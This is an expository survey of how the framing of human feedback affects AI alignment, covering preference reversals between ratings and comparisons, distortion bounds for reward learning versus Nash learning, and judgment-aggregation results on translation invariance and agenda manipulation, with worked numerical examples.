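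Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, keep the weighted sum but allow a separate correction to each response's reward. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum can produce only two of the six possible strict orders, and neither puts the middle response first. With a weight of 1, adding just over 1 to that response's reward would put it first. Nasipuri and colleagues calculate the smallest total correction needed to respect unanimous preferences, and majority preferences too as far as cycles allow. A large total means that the features cannot represent what the annotators want.

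The corrections do not apply to new responses, so only the weighted sum is useful after training. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second version that also penalises the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong. On one dataset with individual annotators' answers, this version made about 16 per cent fewer such errors than the standard method. Nasipuri and colleagues also found an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but say the theorem still holds when it is corrected.

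### Options left off the list

Removing the effect of duplicates does not help if the list lacks an option that people want. On the Moral Machine website, for example, visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. The site collected 40 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, visitors had to choose between two outcomes, such as the deaths of different groups of people.

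Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used Moral Machine data from 1.3 million people to build a system that would resolve ethical dilemmas. It learns a model of people's preferences in advance and combines those preferences when a dilemma arises. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes the method as inferring how much weight each participant gives to each feature of an outcome and combining these weights across the population. A self-driving car would multiply each outcome's features by the combined weights, add up the results and choose the outcome with the highest total.

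Each outcome's score depends only on its own features, so adding a copy of one outcome cannot change the order of the others. But the weights depend on the choices the original survey offered. Suppose everyone thinks a car should ignore gender but, when forced to choose between a man and a woman who are otherwise alike, saves the woman 55 per cent of the time. The combined weights would slightly favour women, and because the system always picks the highest score, it would save the woman every time. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that Noothigattu and colleagues claim only "credible decisions", without saying that such decisions are ethical.

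In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested what happens when people can choose equal treatment. They summarise the Moral Machine as suggesting that people want cars to spare women over men, the young over the old and the rich over the poor. In one of their studies, 843 people from an online panel in the United States could also say that a car should decide without considering personal features. Large majorities wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and social status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people obeying the law over people breaking it.

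Besides adding an option, Bigman asked participants directly about their preferences instead of giving them scenarios, according to *Machine Morality*, an Endeavors article from the University of North Carolina. Some of the difference in results may come from the form of the question. The samples also differed, since the Moral Machine drew volunteers from around the world.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) pointed out in a reply in the same issue of *Nature* that the Moral Machine website had let willing visitors express a preference for equality. It offered them a slider for each of nine characteristics, with one group at each end and equal treatment at the midpoint. But visitors who wanted equality had to place the slider at the midpoint, whereas Bigman and Gray offered equality as a written answer.

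Adding equal treatment lets people give an answer that the original scenarios did not allow, so it is not strictly a change of frame. Someone who would save the woman in a forced choice can also want cars to ignore gender without contradiction. Both surveys can therefore be accurate, each for its own question. A developer who used only the forced choices could not tell whether people wanted the car to act on those preferences.

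## Comparisons, ratings and strength of preference

The form in which people give their answers can change the result, even when the people and the options stay the same.

### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambles, from 1971, are the classic case. Take an invented pair in which P gives a 90 per cent chance of $10 and Q gives a 10 per cent chance of $100. Someone chooses P over Q, but says that P is worth as much to them as a sure $8 and Q as much as a sure $12. No single ranking fits these answers:

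1. Q is as good as $12.
2. $12 is better than $8.
3. $8 is as good as P.
4. So Q is better than P, although the person chose P.

Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same pattern with numerical ratings in place of prices, and treat it as a sign that people construct preferences while answering. For example, people may think more about the size of the prize when naming a price, and more about the odds when choosing. If annotators behave the same way, they could choose response A over response B and still give B the higher score.

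### Ratings and comparisons of AI responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and comparisons agree. They took 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose the better response in each pair or called the two equal. Both groups had the same criteria: accuracy, coherence, harmlessness and their own judgement. The researchers combined three workers' answers for each item and converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a response rated 5 counted as preferred to one rated 4.

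| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two forms disagreed on 59.4 per cent of pairs. In about 45 per cent of pairs, one form gave a tie and the other a winner, which need not be a contradiction, since two responses that both deserve a 6 may still differ slightly. The forms gave opposite winners in 14.2 per cent of pairs, about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner.

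Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so the study does not show anyone contradicting themselves. Ordinary disagreement between people could also explain much of the result. Bansal and colleagues found that one annotator's comparisons agreed with the combined view of three others 62.7 per cent of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. Scored the same way, the table gives 63.1 per cent agreement between ratings and comparisons. The combined answers of three people should be steadier than one person's, so the form of feedback may still have had some effect, but these data do not show how much.

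Bansal and colleagues also put both kinds of question to a single language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58 per cent of about 42,000 pairs and gave opposite winners on 8.9 per cent. This comes closer to a preference reversal, though in a model rather than a person.

Newer studies help to interpret these figures without replicating them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI responses and later judged some of the pairs again. They chose the same response both times in 68 per cent of 75 cases. Nearly a third of answers can therefore change even when the question is asked in the same way, and a test for preference reversals has to allow for this.

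*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had expert annotators judge aesthetic quality both by comparison and by rating. They agreed with one another more in their comparisons than in their ratings. They also used the rating scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. A 4 from one annotator may therefore mean something different from a 4 from another, which matters for any method that adds up ratings.

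### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons avoid differences in rating habits, but they lose information about how much people care. Suppose 60 people prefer response y to response z by 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference, and 40 people prefer z by 0.9. If everyone picks the response they prefer, y wins 60 to 40, even though its supporters gain a total of only 6 and z's supporters would have gained 36.

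Someone who believes in one person, one vote may see nothing wrong with y winning. The result is wrong only if strong preferences should count for more, as Yudkowsky wanted under CEV, and if one person's 0.9 can be compared with another's 0.1. Researchers who study this loss usually make both assumptions. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and define welfare as the total across people.

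Real comparisons do carry some information about strength, because people who barely care tend to choose less consistently. The usual model gives the probability that a person picks y over z as

1 / (1 + e^(−η × (utility of y − utility of z)))

Here η measures how reliably people's choices follow their own preferences. When η is 4.6, someone comparing the best possible response with the worst picks the worst 1 per cent of the time, while someone whose preference has a strength of 0.1 picks the response they like less about 39 per cent of the time. In the example, z would then win about 63 per cent of comparisons, because y's supporters choose almost at random. y wins a majority of comparisons only when η is above about 16.

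This information is incomplete, however. The next table shows two invented populations of 100 people, again with η at 4.6.

| Population | Preferences | How often they pick y | Higher total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 people prefer y by 0.24 | 75% | z, by about 7 |
| | 25 people prefer z by 1 | 1% | |
| Second | 100 people prefer y by 0.057 | 56.5% | y, by about 6 |

In both populations, y wins 56.5 per cent of comparisons. A developer who sees only this win rate cannot tell which response has the higher welfare, and asking more people would only make the estimate of that rate more precise.

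Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem, called non-identifiability, arises unless the link between utility gaps and choice probabilities is linear. If each extra 0.1 of preference raised the chance of picking y by the same amount, the average preference could be calculated from the average win rate. But the usual curve flattens as preferences get stronger. In the first population, z's supporters care about four times as much as y's, but their choices are only about twice as far from an even split (49 percentage points compared with 25).

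### How much welfare a method can lose

A developer who cannot find the best response may still be able to find a fairly good one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss as distortion. This is the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the method's model, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means the method might achieve only half of the possible average utility.

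They first consider training without a penalty for drifting from the original model, in which case reward learning picks the response with the highest Borda score. They compare reward learning with Nash learning from human feedback, which does not reduce the comparisons to a single score for each response. Nash learning treats training as a game between two versions of the model, where the winner is the version whose response people prefer. The solution, known as a maximal lottery, is a version whose responses people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any permitted rival. Developers can approximate it by training a model against versions of itself.

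Nash learning has a guarantee that can be derived in three steps. Let N be the average utility of the version it finds, B that of the best permitted version, and s the chance that a person picks the best possible response over the worst.

1. People prefer the Nash version's responses to the best version's at least half the time, so its win rate minus ½ is at least zero.
2. The curve for choice probabilities is steepest where two utilities are equal and flattens from there. It follows that the win rate minus ½ is at most (η/4) × N − (s − ½) × B.
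3. This second quantity must therefore be at least zero, so B/N is at most (η/4) / (s − ½).

For reward learning, Gölz and colleagues use a similar argument twice, so their upper bound is the square of the bound for Nash learning.

| How often people pick the worst response over the best | η | Nash learning: distortion | Reward learning: distortion at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
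| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The guarantees get weaker as people choose more reliably, because mistakes are the only evidence of how strongly people feel. For large η, distortion grows roughly as η/2 under Nash learning. Under reward learning, it grows at least as fast as η and at most as fast as η².

When there are many options and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee lower distortion than Nash learning. The proof uses a small minority who value one response at 1 and a majority who place a tiny value on every other response. With the right group sizes, every response wins half its comparisons, so no method can identify the one the minority values, even though its average utility is much higher than that of the others.

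Developers normally penalise drift from the original model. Nash learning keeps its guarantee with this penalty, but the distortion of reward learning can grow exponentially with η. The following numbers fill in Gölz and colleagues' example, with η set to 10.

| Number of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,998 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose nearly all comparisons involve C. A beats C about 2.2 times in 10,000, and B beats C about 2.5 times in 10,000 because of the two people who love B. The reward model therefore scores B above A. This ranking does harm if the original model almost never produces C, because the penalty for departing from that model then keeps training from reaching C, which has the highest reward. Training favours B over A instead, although A's average utility is 500 times higher. If training could move the model to C,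 the ranking of A and B would be harmless.

The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the original model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how reward learning performs when the two match. They also prove that the distortion of reward learning has no upper limit under some ways of pairing responses for comparison.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, also including Haghtalab, gives a more favourable assessment. It examines the effect of the mismatch when developers clip rewards (cap extreme values), and its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential result is thus a warning about which responses developers choose for comparison, rather than an estimate of the harm in a typical system.

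### Richer questions

A developer can reduce the loss by making stronger assumptions or by collecting more information from each person. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest welfare in a linear model. In this model, a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the response's known features, and the weights differ between people. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because it ties a person's utilities for all responses to the same weights.

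One comparison per person still does not reveal how evenly a response's benefits are spread, even in the linear model. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person would reveal the full distribution of preferences in their model. A single graded comparison, in which people also say how much better one response is, would do the same.

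Asking each person to compare y and z twice can help distinguish the two populations with a 56.5 per cent win rate. If the first answer does not influence the second, people in the first population would give the same answer both times about 71 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent in the second population. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers some evidence that stronger preferences are more stable. When people first called a response "much better", they preferred it again 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 58.6 per cent for "slightly better".

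To use this information, the developer must record which answers came from the same person and choose a rule that uses that record. Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda rule and maximal lotteries, which look only at the total wins and losses for each pair, cannot beat the earlier limit on distortion, however many comparisons each person makes.

Another option is to show people three responses and ask which is best. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that the answers identify preferences almost completely. The result assumes that choices come from hidden utilities whose distribution across people has a suitable structure.

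Developers can also record how long people take to answer, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes. If people decide faster when they care more, quick choices of z and slow choices of y would suggest that z's supporters have stronger preferences. Developers would need a way to separate strength of preference from other influences on response time. An annotator may answer slowly because a response is long, or quickly because they are tired and have stopped reading.

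Graded answers have a similar weakness, since one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Experts differed widely in how they used a rating scale, which suggests that developers should test whether people use the grades in the same way before treating them as comparable.

### When the forms conflict

All these remedies assume that each person has one set of utilities, which their answers reveal more or less accurately. They can make up for a form that collects too little information, but they cannot resolve a preference reversal. Suppose 100 annotators all choose x over y when they see the two together, but all score y higher when they see each alone. Any rule that respects unanimous preferences must pick x from the comparisons and y from the ratings. Repeated questions and response times might show that both answers are stable and strongly held, but the developer would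 still have to decide which to follow.

To find out whether this happens, a developer would have to ask the same people the questions in both forms and repeat them within each form. If answers differed no more between forms than within them, the disagreement could be random error. If people consistently gave opposite answers in the two forms, the conflict would be real.

When ratings and comparisons conflict, testing which trains the better model may not settle the matter, because the judges in the test must also either rate or compare responses. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. Human judges assessed the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When the judges compared responses directly, training on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate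 by 11.2 points and training on ratings raised it by 5.3. When they rated responses separately, the gains were 4.3 points from training on comparisons and 5 from training on ratings.

The developer could instead choose the form of feedback closest to how people will use the system. Using an assistant that shows one response at a time is more like rating than comparing, which is a reason to give ratings more weight. But seeing two responses together may help an annotator notice an error that would also harm a user who saw only one.

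## Voting on connected propositions

Judgment aggregation is the study of how to combine yes-or-no votes on logically connected propositions. The result can depend on which propositions the group treats as basic.

### Three ways to decide on a move

In 1991 the German parliament debated whether to move from Bonn to Berlin. One motion concerned the parliament, another concerned the government, and a third would have kept the two in the same city. In *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008) adapt this debate to an imaginary committee of three and assume that each institution must be in either Bonn or Berlin.

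| Member | Parliament moves | Government moves | Same city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The answers to any two of these propositions determine the third, so the committee can vote on any of the three pairs and derive the remaining answer.

| Propositions put to the vote | Majority verdicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
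| Parliament moves, government moves | Yes, yes | Both move |
| Parliament moves, same city | Yes, no | Only the parliament moves |
| Government moves, same city | Yes, no | Only the government moves |

Cariani and colleagues work through the first two votes, and the third follows by the same arithmetic. Each pair of propositions leads to a different member's preferred decision. A chair who agreed with member 2 could therefore get that member's result by choosing which pair to put to the vote.

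Voting on all three propositions would not help, because majorities would decide that both institutions should move to Berlin and also that they should be in different cities. The majority's judgments would contradict one another even though each member's are consistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

### Premises and conclusions

The problem first attracted attention in law. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin 2018) describes an example by the legal theorists Kornhauser and Sager, in which three judges decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires payment if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Judge A thinks the contract was valid but not broken, judge B thinks it was broken but not valid, and judge C thinks it was both valid and broken.

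Under premise-based voting, the judges vote on the two conditions and derive the ruling from the results. Each condition passes two to one, so the defendant must pay. Under conclusion-based voting, the judges vote directly on whether the defendant owes damages. Only judge C thinks so, so the defendant pays nothing. Kornhauser and Sager called such a conflict a doctrinal paradox.

Mongin sees merit in both methods, because conclusion-based voting respects the judges' final views and premise-based voting gives the court reasons for its ruling. Dietrich (2004) explains in *A generalised model of judgment aggregation* that a group voting only on the conclusion makes no collective judgment about the premises. The court in the example could reject the claim but could not say whether the contract was invalid or unbroken.

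The law may settle which propositions a court treats as premises, but the committee on Bonn and Berlin has no such rule. Suppose it wants to decide whether both institutions should move. Premise-based voting yields yes if the premises are "parliament moves" and "government moves", but no if they are "parliament moves" and "same city". Conclusion-based voting yields no in both cases, but does not select among the other three arrangements. If the committee voted on each arrangement separately, majorities would reject all four, because three have one supporter each and the fourth, keeping both institutions in Bonn, has none.

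### Other rules and other kinds of judgment

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. They prove that no rule can meet six conditions together when three or more issues are connected in the way that the committee's are:

- It accepts every profile of consistent judgments.
- It always returns consistent judgments.
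- It treats everyone equally.
- When the group splits between two sets of judgments, it does not favour either set.
- Its verdict on each issue depends only on people's answers on that issue.
- Its result does not change when one more person comes to agree with it.

Dietrich and List consider the last two conditions the easiest to question. The condition about separate issues, called independence, has the same role here as independence of irrelevant alternatives has in Arrow's theorem. But it is not obvious why the committee's verdict on "same city" should ignore what members think about the parliament and the government.

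Estimates of quantities raise the same problem. In Dietrich and List's example, three experts forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP), which is the product of the other two. On average, they expect output of 103,000 euros per worker and 30 million workers, which implies a GDP of 3,090 billion euros. Yet their GDP forecasts average about 3,016 billion. The panel's forecast therefore depends on which two of the three quantities it averages. Medians conflict in a similar way, giving 2,756 billion by one calculation and 2,900 billion by the other.

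Averages can also depend on the scale. If one person estimates that a policy will harm 10 people and another estimates 1,000, the ordinary average is 505, but averaging on a logarithmic scale gives 100. Dietrich and List point out that averaging is meaningful only if there is a good reason to use a particular scale. With an odd number of estimates, the median avoids this problem because it depends only on their order.

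### What translation invariance requires

Cariani and colleagues ask which rules give the same collective judgment no matter which of several equivalent sets of basic propositions the group uses. They call this requirement translation invariance.

A position is a full set of yes-or-no answers to the basic propositions. With k basic propositions, there are 2^k positions if every combination of answers is possible. Changing the basic propositions relabels the positions. For example, member 3 wants only the government to move, which is (no, yes) in a vote on the parliament and the government, but (no, no) in a vote on the parliament and "same city".

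Let τ (the Greek letter tau) be such a relabelling, let v₁ to vₙ be the positions of n voters, and let F be the aggregation rule. F is translation invariant if, for every profile and every relabelling,

F(τ(v₁), …, τ(vₙ)) = τ(F(v₁, …, vₙ))

In words, translating everyone's position and then applying the rule must give the same result as applying the rule and then translating the outcome. Majority voting on the basic propositions fails this test. The committee's first vote moves both institutions, which translates to (yes, yes), but its second vote gives (yes, no).

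The idea comes from the philosophy of science. Some philosophers proposed measuring how far a theory is from the truth by counting the basic statements it gets wrong. David Miller objected in 1974 that the count depends on which statements one treats as basic.

Cariani and colleagues give three reasons for wanting a translation-invariant rule:

1. Without one, the group must agree on a frame before it votes. It may be unclear what such a debate would be about, and the group may never settle it.
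2. If the frame affects the result, people can manipulate the result by choosing the frame.
3. In real decisions, several frames can seem equally good. In the debate on Bonn and Berlin, "same city" was a motion in its own right, and there was no apparent reason to treat it as less basic than the others.

Cariani and colleagues do not claim that every group needs such a rule, since a group with good reason to treat certain propositions as premises, as a court may have, can use those. But they see no reason to expect every group decision to have a privileged set of basic propositions. They say that view might be defensible in metaphysics, where some properties could be more fundamental than others.

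### Which rules are translation invariant

Cariani and colleagues' theorem applies to a group of n voters when there are at least log₂(n + 2) basic propositions, and therefore at least n + 2 possible positions. It also requires the group to reach a judgment on every proposition. Under these conditions, a rule is translation invariant exactly when it always adopts some voter's whole position and selects that voter based only on who agrees with whom.

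The proof has two parts. The first shows that the rule must adopt a position that some voter holds:

1. Suppose the rule picks a position, w, that nobody holds. The voters hold at most n positions, so at least one other position, x, also has no supporters.
2. Relabel the positions by exchanging w and x and leaving the rest alone. Every voter's position keeps its label, so the rule receives the same profile and must pick w again.
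3. Translation invariance requires the result to change from w to x. This is a contradiction, so the rule cannot pick a position that nobody holds.

The second part shows that only the pattern of agreement can matter:

1. Take two profiles in which the same voters agree with one another. Some relabelling turns the first profile into the second.
2. If the rule adopts Anna's position in the first profile, translation invariance requires it to adopt Anna's position in the second.
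3. Conversely, relabelling never changes who agrees with whom. A rule that picks a voter on that basis alone will therefore pick the same voter's position in every frame.

One such rule adopts the most common position and breaks ties in favour of the voter who comes first on a fixed list. Cariani and colleagues consider this rule reasonable, so they call their theorem a possibility result. But the rule has two unwelcome consequences.

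No rule covered by the theorem can be anonymous. Suppose all the voters hold different positions and the rule adopts Anna's. If Anna and Ben exchange positions, no two voters agree even then, so the rule must still pick Anna. The result is now Ben's old position, even though the set of submitted positions is the same as before. Cariani and colleagues attribute this to the need to break ties. A developer could break ties by drawing lots, which would give everyone an equal chance, but the result would then depend partly on luck.

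Every rule covered by the theorem is also either a dictatorship or open to manipulation, meaning that someone can sometimes get the verdict they want on a proposition by misreporting their position. In a hypothetical vote on Bonn and Berlin, three people want to move only the parliament, three want to move both the parliament and the government, and one wants to move only the government. The first two positions tie, and a fixed list breaks the tie in favour of moving only the parliament. If the seventh person pretends to want both moved, that position wins by four votes to three, and the government moves as they wished. A group that uses such a rule to avoid arguments over the frame may therefore face tactical voting instead.

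### How many propositions the theorem needs

The example with three members and two basic propositions is below the theorem's bound. Log₂(3 + 2) is about 2.3, so three voters need at least three basic propositions for the theorem to apply. Below the bound, a translation-invariant rule can pick a position that nobody holds. Cariani and colleagues describe one that does so whenever exactly one position has no supporters. In the committee's case, their rule would leave both institutions in Bonn, which none of the three members wants.

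That is also the only complete decision the committee could reach under a rule that is both anonymous and translation invariant. If the rule selected one member's position, a relabelling could swap that position with another member's. The same three positions would still have one supporter each, so anonymity would require the same result, but translation invariance would require the result to change to the other member's position. Only the position with no supporters avoids this conflict.

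The bound grows slowly with the number of voters, from 10 basic propositions for 1,000 people to 20 for a million. A survey that asks the public about two or three principles could easily fall below it, but a long list of principles could exceed it. The committee example shows that framing can also cause problems below the bound.

The theorem also requires the result to stay the same under every possible relabelling, including some highly artificial ones. Apart from changes in order and swaps of yes and no, the committee's three pairs are the only choices for two basic propositions, while there are 840 choices for three. A developer could reasonably ignore most of these, but would need grounds for deciding which to take seriously.

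### Agreement on a combined proposition

Any rule that always adopts somebody's position must accept every proposition that everyone accepts, however complicated. Klaus Nehring, an economist, has argued that this can be undesirable. Suppose three reviewers check an AI system's answer for factual errors, bias and rudeness, and each finds exactly one fault, a different one each. All three agree that the answer has at least one fault, so the rule must give that verdict too. But a majority vote on each fault separately would find no faults, because two of the three reviewers reject each one.

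If the reviewers have separate reasons for their views on each fault, their agreement that the answer has "at least one fault" may be little more than coincidence. Cariani and colleagues reply that this objection assumes the problem divides naturally into independent propositions, whereas translation invariance is meant for problems that do not. Whether the list of faults divides this way depends on the faults and cannot be determined from the votes alone.

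### Leaving questions open

Cariani and colleagues prefer to avoid these difficulties by letting the group leave some questions unanswered. The group can then adopt the most common position or, if several positions tie, accept only the propositions on which they all agree. This rule is anonymous and translation invariant. The committee's three positions tie, so under this rule it accepts that at least one institution should move, but leaves open whether that should be the parliament, the government or both.

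With many propositions, the rule may decide very little. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 1,000 people vote on 20 principles and answer each one by tossing a coin. There are more than a million possible positions, and the chance that no two people share one is about 62 per cent, in which case all 1,000 positions tie. If exactly two people agreed on everything, their position would win and settle all 20 principles for everyone. Real answers would show more agreement than coin tosses, but the rule is still a weak basis for a public decision.

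The rule also ignores how similar positions are. Suppose that 3 people out of 100 reject all 20 principles, while the other 97 each reject a different pair and accept the remaining 18. If these rejections are spread as evenly as possible, every principle has the support of at least 87 people, yet the most common position is to reject all 20.

If a developer tries to correct this by choosing the position closest to everyone else's, the distances between positions still depend on the frame. "Both institutions move" and "only the government moves" differ on one proposition if the committee votes on the parliament and the government, but on two if it votes on the parliament and "same city". Cariani and colleagues prove that a distance measure is translation invariant only if it gives every pair of different positions the same distance, which means it can't show how much they differ. This is because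 a suitable relabelling can turn any pair of different positions into any other pair.

A developer could instead find the most common position on one smaller group of relevant propositions at a time, as Cariani and colleagues tentatively suggest. This should make ties less common, and the result for each group would not depend on how the developer framed the propositions within it. The developer would still have to decide which propositions belong together.

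Whether a developer holds separate votes on two propositions or combines them can change the result, even when the propositions are unrelated. Suppose seven people consider whether an assistant should answer questions about gambling and whether it should make jokes. Three say no to both, two say yes to both, and two say yes to gambling questions but no to jokes. In separate votes, answering gambling questions wins by four votes to three. If the developer combines the two issues, the most common position is to reject both.

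Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, propose a condition that rules out such differences by requiring a rule to give the same results whether a group decides independent sets of issues together or separately. They find that some rules in the literature meet this condition and others do not. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) describes a bundling attack, in which someone deliberately exploits this weakness by combining several issues into one to get the judgment they want.

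### Changing the agenda

Choosing the basic propositions is one way to influence a vote through its agenda, the set of propositions the group considers. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) also covers agendas that add or remove questions. In its example, the chair of a central bank wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members disagree. He drops that question and asks instead whether the economy will grow and whether growth would make prices rise.

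| Member | Prices will rise | Economy will grow | Growth implies inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Majorities accept both new propositions, which together imply that prices will rise. The chair has reversed the board's conclusion without changing anyone's mind. The new agenda requires opinions that the old one did not, so this is not strictly a change of frame. Dietrich counts two agendas as equivalent only if complete answers to one settle exactly the same propositions as complete answers to the other.

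He defines three kinds of protection against someone who controls the agenda:

- Basic: changing the agenda cannot reverse the verdict on a proposition that appears on both the old agenda and the new one.
- Full: changing the agenda cannot reverse any verdict, including those that only follow from the group's other judgments.
- Focal: changing the agenda cannot reverse a verdict that everyone in the group agrees with.

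If an agenda has more than one issue, a rule can provide full protection only if it is a dictatorship or gives the same result whatever people think. Basic protection requires the verdict on each proposition to depend only on people's answers to that proposition. If the group must also adopt any position that all its members hold, combining basic and focal protection leads to dictatorship on nearly every agenda with more than two issues.

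These results are more restrictive than Cariani and colleagues' theorem because Dietrich lets the agenda setter put any single proposition to a vote on its own. The outcome then depends only on people's answers to that proposition, whereas picking the most common position requires their answers to all the propositions. Picking the most common position, with a fixed list to break ties, provides focal protection because the result is always a position that somebody holds. However, the example of the seven people shows that it does not provide basic protection.

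Independence has the opposite weakness. Mongin notes that it stops an agenda setter from changing a verdict by adding or removing other propositions, but not from changing the result by choosing which propositions are basic. Majority voting on where to put the parliament and the government meets the condition. If the committee describes the same rule in terms of the parliament and "same city", the condition fails, because the verdict on "same city" depends on opinions about where each institution should go. Anonymity still holds after any change between equivalent agendas.

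Some agendas avoid the conflict between basic and focal protection. Suppose a developer asks voters whether the highest risk of harm an assistant should accept is at least 1 per cent, at least 5 per cent and at least 10 per cent. Anyone who says yes to one figure must also say yes to the lower ones. Dietrich calls such an agenda nested. With an odd number of voters, majority voting on each proposition gives the same answers as the voter with the median limit, so the group's answers cannot contradict each other. A developer can use this when a question is about how strict to be, but not when it involves several separate considerations.

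### Letting people choose the procedure

A group might try to choose between premise-based and conclusion-based voting by asking its members which they prefer. Bonnefon (2009) found in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* that people's answers can depend on whether the judgments are favourable or unfavourable.

In his first experiment, 260 people read that seven experts had assessed an employee. Four thought the employee was competent and four thought the employee was motivated, but only two thought both. Participants read and rated an argument for each voting procedure, and decided whether the employee was "competent and motivated". After two short unrelated tasks, they answered a second version, in which "incompetent" and "unmotivated" replaced the positive words.

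The second experiment had 244 new participants and replaced "and" with "or". Three experts thought the employee was competent, three thought the employee was motivated, and five thought at least one of these was true. Premise-based voting would reject the claim that the employee was "competent or motivated", while conclusion-based voting would accept it.

| Claim about the employee | Procedure that accepts it | Accepted, positive version | Accepted, negative version |
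|---|---|---|---|
| Has both qualities (260 people) | Premise-based | 61% | 45% |
| Has at least one quality (244 people) | Conclusion-based | 57% | 44% |

In both experiments, a majority accepted the positive claim and rejected the negative one. The change in wording shifted people towards whichever procedure gave the employee a better result, so they did not simply prefer one procedure to the other. Their ratings of the arguments changed only slightly, but opinion was so closely divided that this reversed the majority's decision.

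Everyone answered the positive version first, which might have made them look at the second one differently. Bonnefon thinks the order is unlikely to explain the results, but the experiments cannot rule this out.

A larger difficulty is that the facts differ between the two versions. The pattern of yes and no answers is the same in both, but four experts thought the employee competent in one version and four thought the employee incompetent in the other. The results are therefore not a clear case of framing dependence, which requires equivalent questions. Someone could reasonably want stronger evidence before calling an employee incompetent and unmotivated than before calling one competent and motivated.

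Bonnefon discusses the possibility that people worry more about missing a good employee when the words are positive, and more about condemning one unfairly when they are negative. This could affect which voting procedure they prefer, because when a claim joins two qualities with "and", conclusion-based voting is less likely to accept it wrongly, and premise-based voting is less likely to reject it wrongly. With "or", the reverse is true. Bonnefon does not know whether participants reasoned this way or responded automatically. If they did reason this way, they might be able to resist someone who chose the wording to get a particular result. Either way, a developer who asked the public to choose a voting procedure would need to test whether people choose the same one for permissions and prohibitions.

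### An invented vote on an assistant's answers

Suppose users ask an AI assistant to explain how betting odds work, and the developer wants the public to decide who should get an answer. In a survey of 1,000 people, 380 want the assistant to answer everyone, 340 want it to answer only adults, and 280 want it to answer nobody. The developer can put any two of three propositions to a vote: "answer adults", "answer teenagers" and "treat the two groups alike".

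| Propositions put to the vote | Majority verdicts | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer adults, answer teenagers | Yes (720), no (620) | Answer only adults |
| Answer adults, treat alike | Yes (720), yes (660) | Answer everyone |
| Answer teenagers, treat alike | No (620), yes (660) | Answer nobody |

Each verdict has the support of more than 60 per cent of the public, yet the three votes lead to three different policies. Only the second vote's policy would give a teenager an answer. If the developer adopted the most common position instead, the result would not depend on which propositions it treated as basic. But that policy would also mean answering everyone, and 620 people oppose answering teenagers.

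The developer could argue for the first vote because nobody wants to answer teenagers while refusing adults. The policies can therefore be ordered from strict to permissive, with "answer only adults" in the middle. Only 380 people want a more permissive policy and only 280 want a stricter one, so no majority wants to move in either direction. Dietrich and List mention this as a democratic argument for choosing the median.

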